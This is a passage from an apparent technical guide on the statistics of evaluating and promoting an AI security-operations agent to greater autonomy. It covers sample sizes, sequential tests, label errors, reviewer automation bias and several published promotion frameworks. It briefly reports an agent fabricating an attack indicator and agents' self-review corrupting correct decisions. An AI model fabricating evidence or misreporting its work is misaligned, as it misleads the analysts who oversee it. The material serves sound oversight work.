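The invented SOC gets 9,900 benign alerts a month, so it can measure the false-positive rate precisely within weeks. Malicious alerts take longer to collect. At 100 a month, 299 take about three months to arrive, and 299 severe ones, at ten a month, would take two and a half years.

Those 299 cases support a 1% bound on the miss rate only if the agent catches every one. The invented agent misses about 5% of malicious alerts, so it would probably miss about 15 of the 299. Its results are more likely to support the weaker claim that it misses fewer than 10%. Testing that claim at 80% power would require about 183 malicious alerts, which would take just under two months to collect.

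The agent also has to stay the same while the evidence is collected. Chatrath and colleagues require a new evaluation after any material change to an agent or its tools, so an update in the third month could invalidate the evidence from the first two.

Finding misses among closed alerts is harder still. Of the 9,410 alerts the agent closes in a month, five are malicious. If analysts spend 50 hours auditing a random 300, each of the five has a 3.2% chance of being in the sample. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.032)^5, or about 15%.

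A clean audit also provides almost no evidence about missed attacks. By the clean-run formula, if 300 audited closures are all clean, up to 1% of all closures could still be malicious. That would be 94 of the 100 malicious alerts that arrive each month, so an agent could close almost every attack and still pass. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five misses, analysts would have to check about 4,240 closures, which would take around 707 hours.

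Researchers in other fields have also found it hard to measure rare failures by random sampling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of a defect rate, but the estimate varies widely when defects are rare. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which measures failures as rare as a few in 100,000, direct sampling with a limited number of labels found no failures for most of the models' tasks.

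### Targeted samples and planted attacks

Analysts find more misses if they look where misses are likely, such as among closures that involved administrator accounts or followed a failed search. Suppose 600 of the 9,410 closures fit that description and contain three of the five misses. Auditing 300 of these 600 gives about an 88% chance of finding at least one miss, for the same 50 hours of work. The audit provides no information about the other 8,810 closures, which contain the remaining two misses.

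To estimate the overall rate, the SOC must therefore keep sampling some alerts at random and weight the results, as in shadow mode. The weighted estimate becomes unreliable when the SOC samples very few alerts from some group. In the work on rare failures, estimates for such groups were usually far too low, but when a single rare failure appeared in the sample, its large weight pushed the estimate far too high.

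A simple safeguard is to pick a fixed share of the sample at random. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows that this limits the weight of each case. If a fifth of the sample is random, no case counts for more than five times what it would in a purely random sample.

Planted attacks also support only a narrow claim. If the agent catches all 59 independent planted account takeovers, the SOC can put a 5% upper bound on the agent's miss rate for takeovers of that design, but not for real ones. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) makes the same point about any audit that generates its own cases. A clean result means the auditor found no failure in the mix of cases it generated, but the system may still fail on the live mix. A failure the audit finds may involve a situation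 that is very rare in practice.

Mixing the two kinds of sample can also mislead. Jarmak describes a set of 1,000 items with 20 defects. A sample of 100 in the natural proportions contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample with 40 defects gives a much steadier detection rate, but its overall error rate still needs reweighting.

### Related alerts count as fewer cases

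All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent, but alerts often come in groups. If one attacker guesses passwords on 20 machines, an agent that recognises the pattern in the first alert will probably recognise it in the rest, so the 20 alerts provide much less evidence about the agent than 20 separate attacks would.

The design effect measures how much the grouping costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

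Here m is the number of alerts in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the agent's results within a group. The alerts can be treated as independent when ρ is 0, and the agent gets each group either all right or all wrong when ρ is 1. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8.

The SOC divides its number of alerts by the design effect to get the equivalent number of independent cases. If the 299 malicious alerts arrived in groups of 20, they would count as about 62 independent cases, and a clean run would support a bound of roughly 5% instead of 1%. Getting back to 1% would require about 1,435 malicious alerts, which would take more than 14 months to arrive.

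The SOC can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because it can't see whether failures cluster. It has to take ρ from earlier results that include failures, or assume the worst and count each attack once. Counting attacks is safer for a promotion decision and easier to explain to managers.

Running the agent five times on one alert shows how consistent it is, but Chatrath and colleagues count those runs as one case. They also group cases by patient or customer when the cases share a common cause. In a SOC, cases could be grouped by attack, detection rule or customer, depending on what the agent's errors have in common.

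### Stopping early by plan

To fix the sample size in advance, the SOC has to guess how good the agent is before testing it. If the guess is wrong, the SOC may collect 630 cases when 120 would have been enough. A sequential test is designed for repeated checks, so the SOC can stop once it has enough evidence. It can't do this by checking an ordinary confidence bound every week and stopping when the result looks good, because that bound is valid only for a number of cases chosen beforehand.

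One version works like a series of bets that the agent is safe. Suppose the invented SOC wants to show that the wrong-action rate is below 5%. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies the score by 1.04 after each correct proposal and by 0.24 after each wrong one, and stops when the score reaches 20.

If the true wrong-action rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.04 + 0.05 × 0.24 = 1, so the score stays the same on average. At a higher rate, it shrinks on average. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses this method to certify AI agents and relies on a theorem that Ville proved in 1939. In this example, the theorem means that an agent with a wrong-action rate of 5% or more has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, however often the SOC checks it.

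The agent passes after 77 proposals if none is wrong, 114 if one is wrong and 152 if two are. That is 18 to 28 more proposals than a fixed test requires when it allows the same number of failures. In return, the SOC doesn't have to decide beforehand how many failures to allow, and a very good agent finishes in about six weeks. The SOC can also give up on a poor agent at any time.

The SOC must put the multipliers, the target and the definition of a wrong proposal in writing before the first case. It must also group related cases. The guarantee in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* holds only if earlier results don't raise the agent's chance of success on the next case above the rate the test is meant to rule out. A run of near-identical alerts from one attack can raise it that far, so the SOC should update the score once per attack.

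Sequential tests can also use targeted sampling. *CELEUS* (2026) selects the cases predicted to be most informative and still limits the chance of a false conclusion at every check. However, reported savings from early stopping need careful reading. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) cut costs by about 50% with a stopping rule set in advance, but it did so by reducing repeated calls to a model, which are far cheaper than an analyst's judgements.

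### How many expert evaluations automation takes

The most direct research on this question is Cho and Sun's *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026). They studied a system in which one model answers a question, a second scores the answer, and the first revises it for up to ten rounds. The organisation has to choose how high the score must be, and how many rounds to allow, before the system releases an answer without human review.

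Experts first judge a set of answers that the system would release. An exact binomial test then checks each combination of score and rounds, with a correction for testing many combinations. Among the combinations whose error rate is demonstrably below the tolerance, the method selects the one that automates the most work. If none passes, people handle everything.

Cho and Sun tried this on questions about financial reports, with a 5% error tolerance and 90% confidence. On average, the system automated 2.5% of questions with 1,000 evaluations and 24.17% with 5,000.

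One combination could automate 25% of the questions with an error rate of 1.2%. The method approved it in only 3 of 30 repetitions with 1,000 evaluations, but in 29 of 30 with 5,000. The system was the same in both cases, and the extra evaluations provided the evidence that it was good enough. At ten minutes each, 5,000 evaluations would take a SOC's analysts about 833 hours.

The experiment needed many of those judgements because it tested 30 combinations at once, and an expert's judgement counts only towards the combinations that would have released that answer. A SOC that tests one fixed version of its agent should need far fewer. Cho and Sun graded the answers against a benchmark's corrected solutions, so their experiment shows how many judgements the method needs, but not how well working experts would make them.

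Their other results confirm that approval takes more evaluations when the error rate is closer to the tolerance. On a harder set of questions, 800 evaluations never led to approval at a 5% tolerance, although the best combination had a measured error rate of only 1.48%. At a 10% tolerance, 800 evaluations led to approval in 22 of 30 repetitions. In simulations, the number of evaluations required rose from 600 to 16,300 as the gap between the error rate and the tolerance shrank from five percentage points to one.

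The number of evaluations rises with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin requires about four times as many evaluations. Cho and Sun also prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case, even one that chooses which answers to evaluate as it goes.

Automated labelling can reduce the experts' share of the work. Li and colleagues tested coding agents to find out when the chance of meeting a new kind of failure had dropped below 10%. With a trusted label for every session, this took 3,045 sessions on average. When an imperfect automatic labeller did most of the labelling and the researchers corrected for its errors, they needed 896 trusted labels but 8,943 sessions.

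This is a good trade for a SOC with plenty of alerts and few analysts, so it suits tests on benign alerts. It doesn't help with rare attacks, where the number of cases is a tighter limit than analyst time.

### When the number is out of reach

Some standards of evidence require more cases than any SOC can collect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives sample sizes from how bad each mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, testers need at least 915 clean cases for a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1%, and 92,097 for 0.01%. According to the paper, testers can achieve 915 cases but not 92,097.

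A SOC in this position can first reconsider the failure rate it needs to exclude. If it makes an action easier to undo, it may be able to accept a 5% bound instead of 1%, in which case it needs 59 consecutive cases without a failure instead of 299. The higher bound is justified only if easier reversal reduces the harm from each error. Slow arrival of cases doesn't justify it, because raising the bound doesn't reduce the risk.

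The SOC can also pool similar cases. An office with six isolations a quarter would need about two and a half years to collect 59. One clean year gives 24 cases and a bound of 11.7%, while a clean year at three such offices gives 72 cases and a bound of 4.1%. Pooling assumes that the agent performs equally well at all three offices, so it can hide a weakness at one of them. Taneja and Weber suggest pooling across resources within a class of action, but Jarmak warns against transferring evidence from one class to another. The SOC may be able to pool laptop cases from two offices, but not laptop cases with domain controller cases.

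If the evidence is still insufficient, the SOC should keep the approval step and record why. Chatrath and colleagues allow "insufficient evidence" as a result, which is more accurate than calling the agent unsafe and gives the SOC a reason to continue testing. For some actions, no number of cases is enough. Taneja and Weber's tool never promotes 13 of its 33 kinds of action, including credential access and destructive commands, because a mistake could cause permanent loss even after a clean record.

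A partial promotion is often possible. The hypothetical SOC might collect enough evidence within months to let the agent close common, low-severity alerts alone, while analysts still check every closure involving a server or an administrator account. Common alerts account for most of the work, so the SOC would gain much of the benefit without claiming to know how the agent handles attacks it has hardly seen.

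## How noisy data leads to wrong promotions

A SOC can collect every case its sample-size calculation requires and still promote the wrong agent. The calculation assumes that the SOC tests one agent once, that the labels are right, and that the test cases resemble the ones the agent will handle later. All three assumptions often fail.

### Lucky runs and repeated checks

Suppose a SOC promotes an agent that gets at least 48 of 50 proposals right. An agent with a true accuracy of 90% gets 45 right on average, but it sometimes does better by luck. Its chance of passing is the sum of the probabilities of getting 48, 49 and 50 right:

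0.078 + 0.029 + 0.005 = 0.112

An 11% risk may be acceptable for a single test. If the SOC repeats the test on every new batch of 50 proposals, however, the agent gets another chance each time. The probability that it passes at least one of ten independent tests is:

1 − (1 − 0.112)^10 = 0.69

The hypothetical SOC would run these ten tests in about eight months. A manager who checks the results every few weeks and promotes the agent as soon as they look good enough is following this procedure, probably without realising it.

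A dashboard that always shows the latest 50 proposals makes the problem worse, because it allows 451 checks over the same 500 proposals. The checks overlap, but they include the original ten, so the chance of a lucky pass is above 69%. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a framework for promoting agents one skill at a time. It bases promotion on separate windows of cases and uses overlapping windows only for monitoring.

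Their framework also requires that the agent need correcting less often than it did three windows earlier. An agent can easily meet this condition by luck. If its error rate stays at 10%, one window of 50 cases will contain fewer errors than an earlier one about 43% of the time. An agent that never needs correcting can't meet the condition, because its correction rate can't fall below zero.

A lucky promotion usually follows several failed checks, so the SOC should log every check, passed or failed. It can also set the number of checks in advance and make each one stricter. With ten planned checks that each require 50 correct out of 50, the 90% agent has about a 5% chance of passing at least one. An agent with 99% accuracy passes each check 61% of the time and will almost certainly pass at least one of the ten.

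### Choosing the best of ten

Testing ten versions of an agent once each has the same effect as testing one version ten times. Suppose engineers write ten versions of the agent's instructions, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and test each on a different set of 50 alerts. The chance that at least one version gets 48 or more right is again 69%. The best of the ten scores averages about 48, or 96%.

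On its next 50 alerts, the winner averages 45, like the others. It hasn't become worse, but the engineers picked it partly because it was lucky on the first test, and that luck has no effect on the second. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

If some versions really are better, the winner is probably one of them, but its score still exaggerates its lead. Suppose the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. In a test of 50 alerts, luck adds a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. The share of a version's lead that should last is roughly:

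2² / (2² + 4.2²) = 0.18

A version that scores six points above average is therefore probably only about one point better than average. With 500 alerts per version, the standard deviation due to luck falls to 1.3 points, and about four of the six points should reflect a real difference.

The SOC therefore needs a test set of alerts that weren't used to choose the winner. Jarmak likewise warns that choosing the best threshold and reporting its performance on the same small set gives an optimistic result. Dividing the alerts at random isn't enough, because alerts from one attack may end up in both sets. The SOC should keep all alerts from an attack in one set or, as with tuning, test on a later period.

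Engineers can use a test set as fresh data only once. If the winning version fails and they try another on the same alerts, they are again choosing among several scores.

### Wrong labels

Even a fresh test set may contain wrong labels, and small labelling errors have a large effect when attacks are rare. Suppose the invented SOC's reviewers correctly label all 100 malicious alerts in a month, but also mislabel 1% of the 9,900 benign ones as malicious. Then 99 of their 199 malicious labels, about half, are wrong.

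Suppose the agent misses 5% of attacks and escalates 5% of benign alerts. It wrongly closes five real attacks and correctly closes about 94 of the 99 mislabelled alerts. The SOC counts all these closures as misses, 99 out of 199 alerts labelled malicious, and reports a miss rate of 50%. The measured false-positive rate stays at about 5%, because the 99 mislabelled alerts are a tiny share of the benign ones.

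If the SOC knows how often reviewers mislabel benign alerts, it can correct the count:

estimated misses = "malicious" alerts closed − (mislabelled benign alerts × share of benign alerts the agent closes)

This gives 99 − (99 × 0.95), or about five misses among the 100 real attacks. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimated mislabeling rate. If the SOC believes that reviewers mislabel 0.9% of benign alerts instead of 1%, the same calculation gives about 14 misses among 110 attacks, a miss rate of 13%. Having someone recheck all 199 malicious labels is safer, and takes about 33 hours at ten minutes each.

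The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) cites analyses that found wrong labels in several popular datasets used to test security software. According to the survey, people commonly label network traffic by the time of an attack and the addresses of the attacker and victim, which can give harmless traffic between the same two machines an attack label. The widely used dataset CIC-IDS2017 had systematic errors, and *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) cites work showing that such errors substantially change reported detection performance.

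A wrong label can make a correct decision look like a mistake. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a request, labelled benign, for software to hijack a vehicle's controls. The detector flagged the request, and the test counted this as a false positive.

Labels are also wrong when an attack goes undiscovered. *STRisk* (2024) used statistical models to identify probable victims among 3,016 organisations without a known breach. It relabelled 347 of them as victims, which raised the number of victims in its data from 795 to 1,142. The new labels may be more accurate, but they are still predictions, so a similar model would score well against them partly because it makes the same predictions.

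*When Benign Is Unverified* (2026), a study of malware traces in computer memory, distinguishes random labelling errors from "benign" labels that may mean only that nobody confirmed an attack. A machine with such a label may have the same warning signs that an analyst would cite when escalating a case. The paper flags records whose evidence contradicts their label and keeps them out of its strictest training data. A SOC can similarly separate alerts that someone has shown to be harmless from those in which nobody found anything.

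### How much analysts disagree

Experienced staff often disagree about the same alert. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, twelve analysts each judged six cases, with about five minutes per case. Only one case got a correct answer from all twelve. Three analysts dismissed a real connection to an attacker's control server as a false alarm.

The study's labels are open to dispute. It classes one case, involving Windows connection checks, as a false alarm, but calls it a true alarm in a footnote because the machine should never have produced that traffic. If the footnote is right, the share of correct decisions falls from 83% to 75%.

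Analysts also reach their verdicts in different ways. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, observed five junior analysts conducting 400 investigations. The analysts looked at related alerts in only about half of the investigations and often relied on their memory of similar cases. A more uniform procedure may help. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which following a set order of steps raised the odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167%. With that improvement, an analyst who is right 70% of the time would be right about 86% of the time.

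The percentage of alerts on which two people agree is a poor measure of consistency, because they will agree on most alerts if both close nearly everything. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two reviewers would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Jarmak gives an example in which two reviewers agree on 90% of items but have a kappa of only 0.44, because each passes 90% of the items. In the invented SOC's month of shadow mode, the agent and the analysts agreed on 96.1% of alerts. They would have agreed on 87.9% by chance, so kappa is about 0.68.

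Begimher and colleagues report a kappa of 0.87 for the engineers who labelled their staged attacks, although the engineers agreed on only 94.2% of verdicts. Kappa is higher in this test because the mix of attacks and benign cases was more even, so the engineers would agree less often by chance. So a SOC shouldn't compare kappa values from two tests without also comparing their shares of malicious alerts.

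When experts can't settle some labels, the SOC can calculate how much those labels affect an agent's measured performance. Taneja and Weber checked 100 of their tool's warnings by hand and judged 92 correct. Three of those 92 judgements were arguable, and reversing them would lower precision to 89%. Reversing six would lower it to 86%. If a similar change would put an agent below the SOC's required standard, the SOC needs better labels before it can decide whether to promote the agent.

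### Errors the agent shares with its judge

High agreement is misleading when the agent and the person or model judging it make the same mistakes. Suppose the invented agent misses 20 of 100 attacks, and reviewers wrongly label 15 attacks benign. The effect on the measured miss rate depends on which 15 they mislabel:

| | Reviewers' errors are random | Reviewers make the agent's errors |
|---|---|---|
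| Attacks with a malicious label | 85 | 85 |
| Of these, closed by the agent | 17 | 5 |
| Measured miss rate | 20% | 6% |
| True miss rate | 20% | 20% |

If the reviewers' errors are random, the measured miss rate is still right on average. But if all 15 errors are on attacks the agent also missed, the SOC counts those attacks as correct closures, and the agent looks more than three times as good as it is. The earlier correction for known labelling errors doesn't solve this, because it assumes reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the agent's.

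People and agents can make the same mistakes because they use the same shortcuts. In 24 of the investigations that Kersten and colleagues observed, analysts cited a "404" response (web page not found) as a direct reason to dismiss the alert. None of those alerts came from a successful attack. But in the replay by Tsegai and colleagues, most attack alerts came from web-server errors caused by an attacker's scans. An agent that learned from analysts to dismiss such errors would miss these scans, and the same analysts would probably mark its decisions correct.

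AI judges have a similar weakness. The five common methods that Tsegai and colleagues compared with AIDA all used the same model, and all five missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts. If their errors had been unrelated, their individual miss rates imply that all five would have missed at most about 17 of the same alerts. A majority vote among the five would have unanimously closed all 26 alerts.

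Asking the agent to review its own answer was worse than leaving the answer alone. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. Another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. AIDA's separate judge, which weighed the collected evidence against a challenge from another agent, corrected 31 proposed decisions and made none wrong. Jarmak suggests using judges from different model families, but warns that they may still make the same errors.

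Reviewing only the cases where an agent and its judge disagree can make the agent look better without revealing errors they share. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers relabelled all 84 responses on which an automatic evaluator and the original human label disagreed. Without knowing either verdict, they reversed 18 of the human labels, which removed 18 apparent errors from the evaluator's record. The review couldn't add any errors, because it didn't cover cases where the evaluator and the original label agreed.

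The SOC needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's or the analysts' judgement, such as planted attacks, incidents that come to light later, and full forensic examinations of a few machines. If an agent has a low miss rate on alerts labelled by analysts but misses many planted attacks, a likely explanation is that the agent and the analysts miss the same kinds of attack. The planted attacks may also be harder to detect, so analysts should label them too, without knowing which alerts were planted.

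### Approval without reading

The most extreme shared error occurs when a reviewer approves whatever the agent proposes. If reviewers approve a share u of proposals unread and judge the rest perfectly, an agent with accuracy p has an acceptance rate of:

u + (1 − u)p

Suppose reviewers approve 80% of proposals without reading them. An agent that is right 80% of the time then has an acceptance rate of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96%. An agent that is right only half the time still reaches 90%.

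This also weakens the clean-run test. An agent that is wrong once in five proposals has about two chances in a million of getting 59 in a row right, but a 9% chance of getting 59 approvals in a row from these reviewers. If the SOC restarts the count after each rejection, the agent will pass after about 250 proposals on average, which takes just over four months in the invented SOC.

Automation bias is excessive reliance on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms of it, following wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system didn't flag. In a SOC, a reviewer may approve a wrong isolation or accept that an attack is benign. The paper also examines whether AI models that check code for weaknesses rely too much on a tool's assurances. Replacing the human reviewer with another model may not solve the problem.

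The most direct evidence from security is Bono's trial, in which analysts who saw the phishing agent's wrong verdict missed the malicious email far more often than those working without it. A larger randomised experiment on another task, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), helps explain when this happens. Its 2,784 participants checked AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one if the correction took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. A SOC interface adds the same kind of effort if analysts can approve an isolation with one click but must give a written reason to reject it.

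Reviewers also differ in how readily they defer to the AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested how people used advice in national security scenarios. How willing they were to change their answers to match the advice varied with their background in AI, their trust in AI and their accuracy in practice rounds. The acceptance rate can therefore rise because the SOC hires a more trusting reviewer, even if the agent performs no better.

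Familiarity can have a similar effect. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts became more comfortable trusting the agent as they adapted its behaviour to their habits. Better instructions may have justified some of that trust, but the study couldn't separate trust from accuracy. The agent once made up an indicator of an attack, and analysts found out only when someone asked where it had come from.

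Very short approval times and reviewers who never reject anything are warning signs of inattentive review. A stronger check is to insert a few wrong proposals into the queue and block the tools from carrying them out. Weber and Taneja recommend periodic checks of this kind because a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped paying attention.

These checks can reveal careless approval, but they can't correct the acceptance rate. Suppose reviewers approve 16 of 20 planted wrong proposals. The 95% interval for the careless approval rate runs from about 56% to 94%. With an acceptance rate of 96%, the formula gives an accuracy between about 30% and 91%. The SOC therefore has to discard the approvals as evidence and have someone judge the proposals again without seeing the agent's recommendation.

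*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they make their own decision before seeing it. The same literature also shows that explanations can increase over-reliance unless checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. A well-written justification from an agent may therefore make the agent's mistakes harder to catch.

### Clean records that describe the reviewer

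Careful reviewers can also make an agent's record look too good, because the wrong proposals they reject never become wrong actions. If 12 of the invented agent's 60 proposed isolations are wrong and a careful reviewer rejects all 12, managers see 48 completed isolations with no errors. But 20% of the agent's proposals were wrong, the same rate as with the careless reviewers.

Taneja and Weber acknowledge this problem in their own tool, which counts only approved actions. They say they know of no way to work out from the approval record alone how often the agent would fail without review.

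More approvals make the estimate of how often reviewers approve proposals more precise, but they don't show how often the proposals are right. After ten months, the invented SOC would have 600 proposals, and the 95% interval around an acceptance rate of 96% would narrow to between 94% and 97%. The agent's true accuracy of 80% lies far outside that interval.

Counting rejected proposals solves the problem if the reviewer is careful; otherwise, the SOC needs new judgements of the proposals. It should also follow up on rejections, because a reviewer may reject a correct isolation for a reason unrelated to the agent, such as an executive needing the laptop for a meeting.

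### Unrepresentative periods

An agent's results can be accurate for the test period but predict later performance poorly. Suppose the agent misses 1% of malicious phishing alerts and 40% of malicious account takeover alerts. During the test quarter, 95 of every 100 malicious alerts are phishing and five are takeovers, so it misses about three. In the next quarter, 60 of every 100 are phishing and 40 are takeovers, so the same agent misses about 17.

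If the SOC knows the miss rate for each type of attack, it can recalculate the overall miss rate for a different mix of attacks. It can't do this for a type that never occurred during the test. If attacks are independent, a type that occurs four times a year on average has about a 37% chance of not occurring in a given quarter and about a 2% chance of not occurring in a full year.

Large datasets can have the same gap. The corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 used in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* contains more than 1.7 million records of network connections, but only 36 belong to the infiltration category and 11 to Heartbleed, an attack on a flaw in encryption software. The paper excluded both categories from its experiments, so its results provide no evidence about either.

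Practical choices can also make a test period unusual. Tsegai and colleagues chose the scenario with the fewest alerts of the eight because they had to run several agents on it repeatedly. That was sensible for comparing agents, but one four-day scenario can't represent a year in a SOC. Kersten and colleagues injected ten attacks into their study because real ones were too rare to collect in time. This let them observe how analysts handled serious cases, but their mix of alerts no longer matched the normal queue.

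Staff can unintentionally give an agent an easy sample of alerts. Banstola and colleagues let analysts choose which tickets to give their agent. If analysts with this choice keep the strange alerts for themselves, the agent's record will consist mainly of routine ones. The SOC should either assign alerts to the agent at random or record which ones people withheld and why.

Before using a quarter's results, the SOC can compare that quarter's mix of alert types, severities, machines and working hours with the previous year's. It should also list the types of attack that the promotion would expose the organisation to and count how many of each the agent has handled. Planted attacks can fill some of the gaps. Where gaps remain, the promotion should cover only the types of alert that the agent has handled often enough.

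### Which errors more data can cure

The table ranks the errors from the easiest to the hardest to cure by collecting more data of the same kind.

| Source of error | Does more data of the same kind cure it? | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in one planned test | Yes | Wide confidence interval | More independent cases |
| Repeated checks or choosing the best of many | Partly: larger tests help, but more attempts make it worse | A pass after many failures, or a winner whose score falls back | Limit the attempts and use a fresh test set |
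| An unrepresentative period | Only if the new data include the missing conditions | An unusual mix of alerts, or no cases of some attacks | Planted attacks, a different period or a narrower promotion |
| Random labelling errors | No, except that more data make a correction more precise when the error rates are known | Experts disagree when they label cases separately | Recheck the labels, especially the malicious ones |
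| Records filtered by a careful reviewer | No | Few wrong actions but many rejected proposals | Count every proposal |
| Inattentive approval | No | Fast approvals, or approval of planted wrong proposals | New judgements by people who can't see the agent's answer |
| Errors shared with the judge | No | High agreement on ordinary alerts but many missed planted attacks | Evidence that depends on neither the agent nor its judge |

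## Writing and applying the promotion rule

A promotion rule states, before the test begins, what evidence is needed to give an agent more autonomy and who decides. If managers settle these questions after seeing the results, they can choose whichever standard the agent met. Several published rules could serve as models, but a SOC would need to adapt any of them.

### The Agentic Trust Framework

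Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) names its four levels after jobs. An Intern reads data and reports. A Junior agent recommends actions and carries them out once a person approves. A Senior agent acts within set limits and notifies people afterwards, and a Principal runs its own area and escalates only unusual cases. For each promotion, the agent has to pass five gates, covering performance, security, business value, past incidents and sign-off:

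| Requirement | Intern to Junior | Junior to Senior | Senior to Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the current level | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Accuracy | None set | Above 95% | Above 99% |
| Availability | Above 99% | Above 99.5% | Above 99.9% |
| Security | Vulnerability assessment and configuration audit | Also a penetration test | Also adversarial testing |
| Business value | Success measures, a baseline and stakeholder agreement | Also a return-on-investment calculation | Same as for Senior |
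| Incidents | No critical incidents | Also root causes analysed and fixes verified | Same as for Senior |
| Sign-off | Technical and business owners | Also the security team | Also the risk committee |

The step from Junior to Senior matters most because it removes prior approval. The framework sets a minimum time for it but no minimum number of cases. In four weeks, the invented SOC's agent proposes about 55 isolations, so it can make two mistakes and still exceed 95% accuracy. An agent with a true accuracy of 90% would exceed that threshold about 8% of the time, which some SOCs could accept. A SOC with six isolations a quarter would see about two proposals in four weeks. If both were correct, the agent's measured accuracy would be 100%, but two correct proposals can't rule out a failure rate as high as 77.6%.

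The standard for Principal has the same weakness. About 110 isolations occur in eight weeks, and with one mistake, accuracy would still be above 99%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate would then be 4.2%, far above the 1% that the standard implies.

The Cloud Security Alliance also describes the 95% threshold as "accuracy" in the list of gates but as an acceptance rate in the description of the Junior level. The difference could decide a promotion, because the agent in the earlier example of careless reviewers would pass on acceptance (96%) but fail on accuracy (80%).

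The framework requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal. This is too late for a security agent, because a Senior agent already acts alone on material that attackers may have written. A SOC should require these tests for promotion to Senior, when the agent stops needing approval to act. The sign-off gate is worth copying unchanged, because the people who would bear the consequences of a mistake have to agree to the promotion.

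### A weighted score over 50 actions

Amazon Web Services (AWS) promotes agents on a single score. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* calculates it over the last 50 actions, from five measures that each run from 0 to 100:

score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

Consistency is how little the agent's pattern of tool use changes. Compliance covers its reasoning before it acts and its adherence to guardrails. Efficiency means avoiding needless retries.

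Every new agent starts in tier T1, where it can only read. T2 begins at 41 points and adds write operations, with human approval for risky ones. T3 begins at 71 points and lets the agent execute and modify, while people review anomalies. T4 begins at 91 points and gives the agent full access, with people checking its work afterwards. To enter a tier, the agent must stay at least five points above the tier's lower limit for a whole window, so entering T4 requires at least 96 points.

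Fifty actions without an error put an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate, but the rule doesn't require an error-free record. An agent with perfect scores on the other four measures needs only 84% accuracy to reach 96 points, so it could get eight of its last 50 actions wrong and still qualify for full access.

AWS has a partial safeguard against this. The safety measure is capped by how often operators reject proposals, so a 30% rejection rate limits safety to 70. To reach 96 points, the agent would need about 91% accuracy if operators rejected every wrong action, but only 84% if they approved everything unread.

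For a SOC, the larger problem is that the score covers the whole agent. Suppose the hypothetical agent takes one action on each of its 10,000 monthly alerts and proposes 60 isolations. About 74% of all 50-action windows would then contain no isolations, so the agent could gain the authority to isolate machines because it searches logs well. AWS offers its weights and tiers as a starting template, so a SOC could keep a separate score for isolations. The agent would propose enough isolations to fill a 50-action window in about 25 days.

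Two other parts of the design are stronger. Safety has its own minimum, and good results elsewhere can't make up for missing it. Each new version of the agent must also pass adversarial tests before release, and it fails if it makes even one unauthorised tool call.

### Fewer corrections and a person's authorisation

Weber and Taneja promote one skill at a time in their Digital Apprentice framework. An agent moves up when it meets all of these conditions:

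- People corrected a smaller share of its outputs in the latest window than three windows earlier.
- The latest correction rate is at or below a set threshold.
- If the organisation has a validated quality scorer, a set share of the outputs reaches an acceptable score.
- A person authorises the promotion and the system records it.

A SOC can't apply the rule until it chooses the window size and the thresholds, which the paper leaves open. Suppose the invented SOC uses monthly windows of 60 isolations and a threshold of 5%. Reviewers correct seven proposals in the first month and two in the fourth. The agent qualifies with a fourth-month correction rate of 3.3%, but the upper confidence bound on that rate is 10.1%, and requiring improvement does not reduce this uncertainty.

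The rule is also untested. Weber and Taneja ran a pilot to examine whether their software could restore the quality of answers after the topic changed. Each part used 40 to 60 prompts, and an AI judge scored the answers. No agent went through the promotion conditions.

*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a similar rule. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The rule scores an agent on self-assessment, judgement about when to ask for help, goals reached, decisions it did not have to reverse, and adaptation after a refusal. The system may recommend a promotion when all five scores reach their thresholds over at least 20 sessions, no score is declining, and no strongly negative event has occurred in 30 days. A person must approve every promotion, and operators can't turn this requirement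 off.

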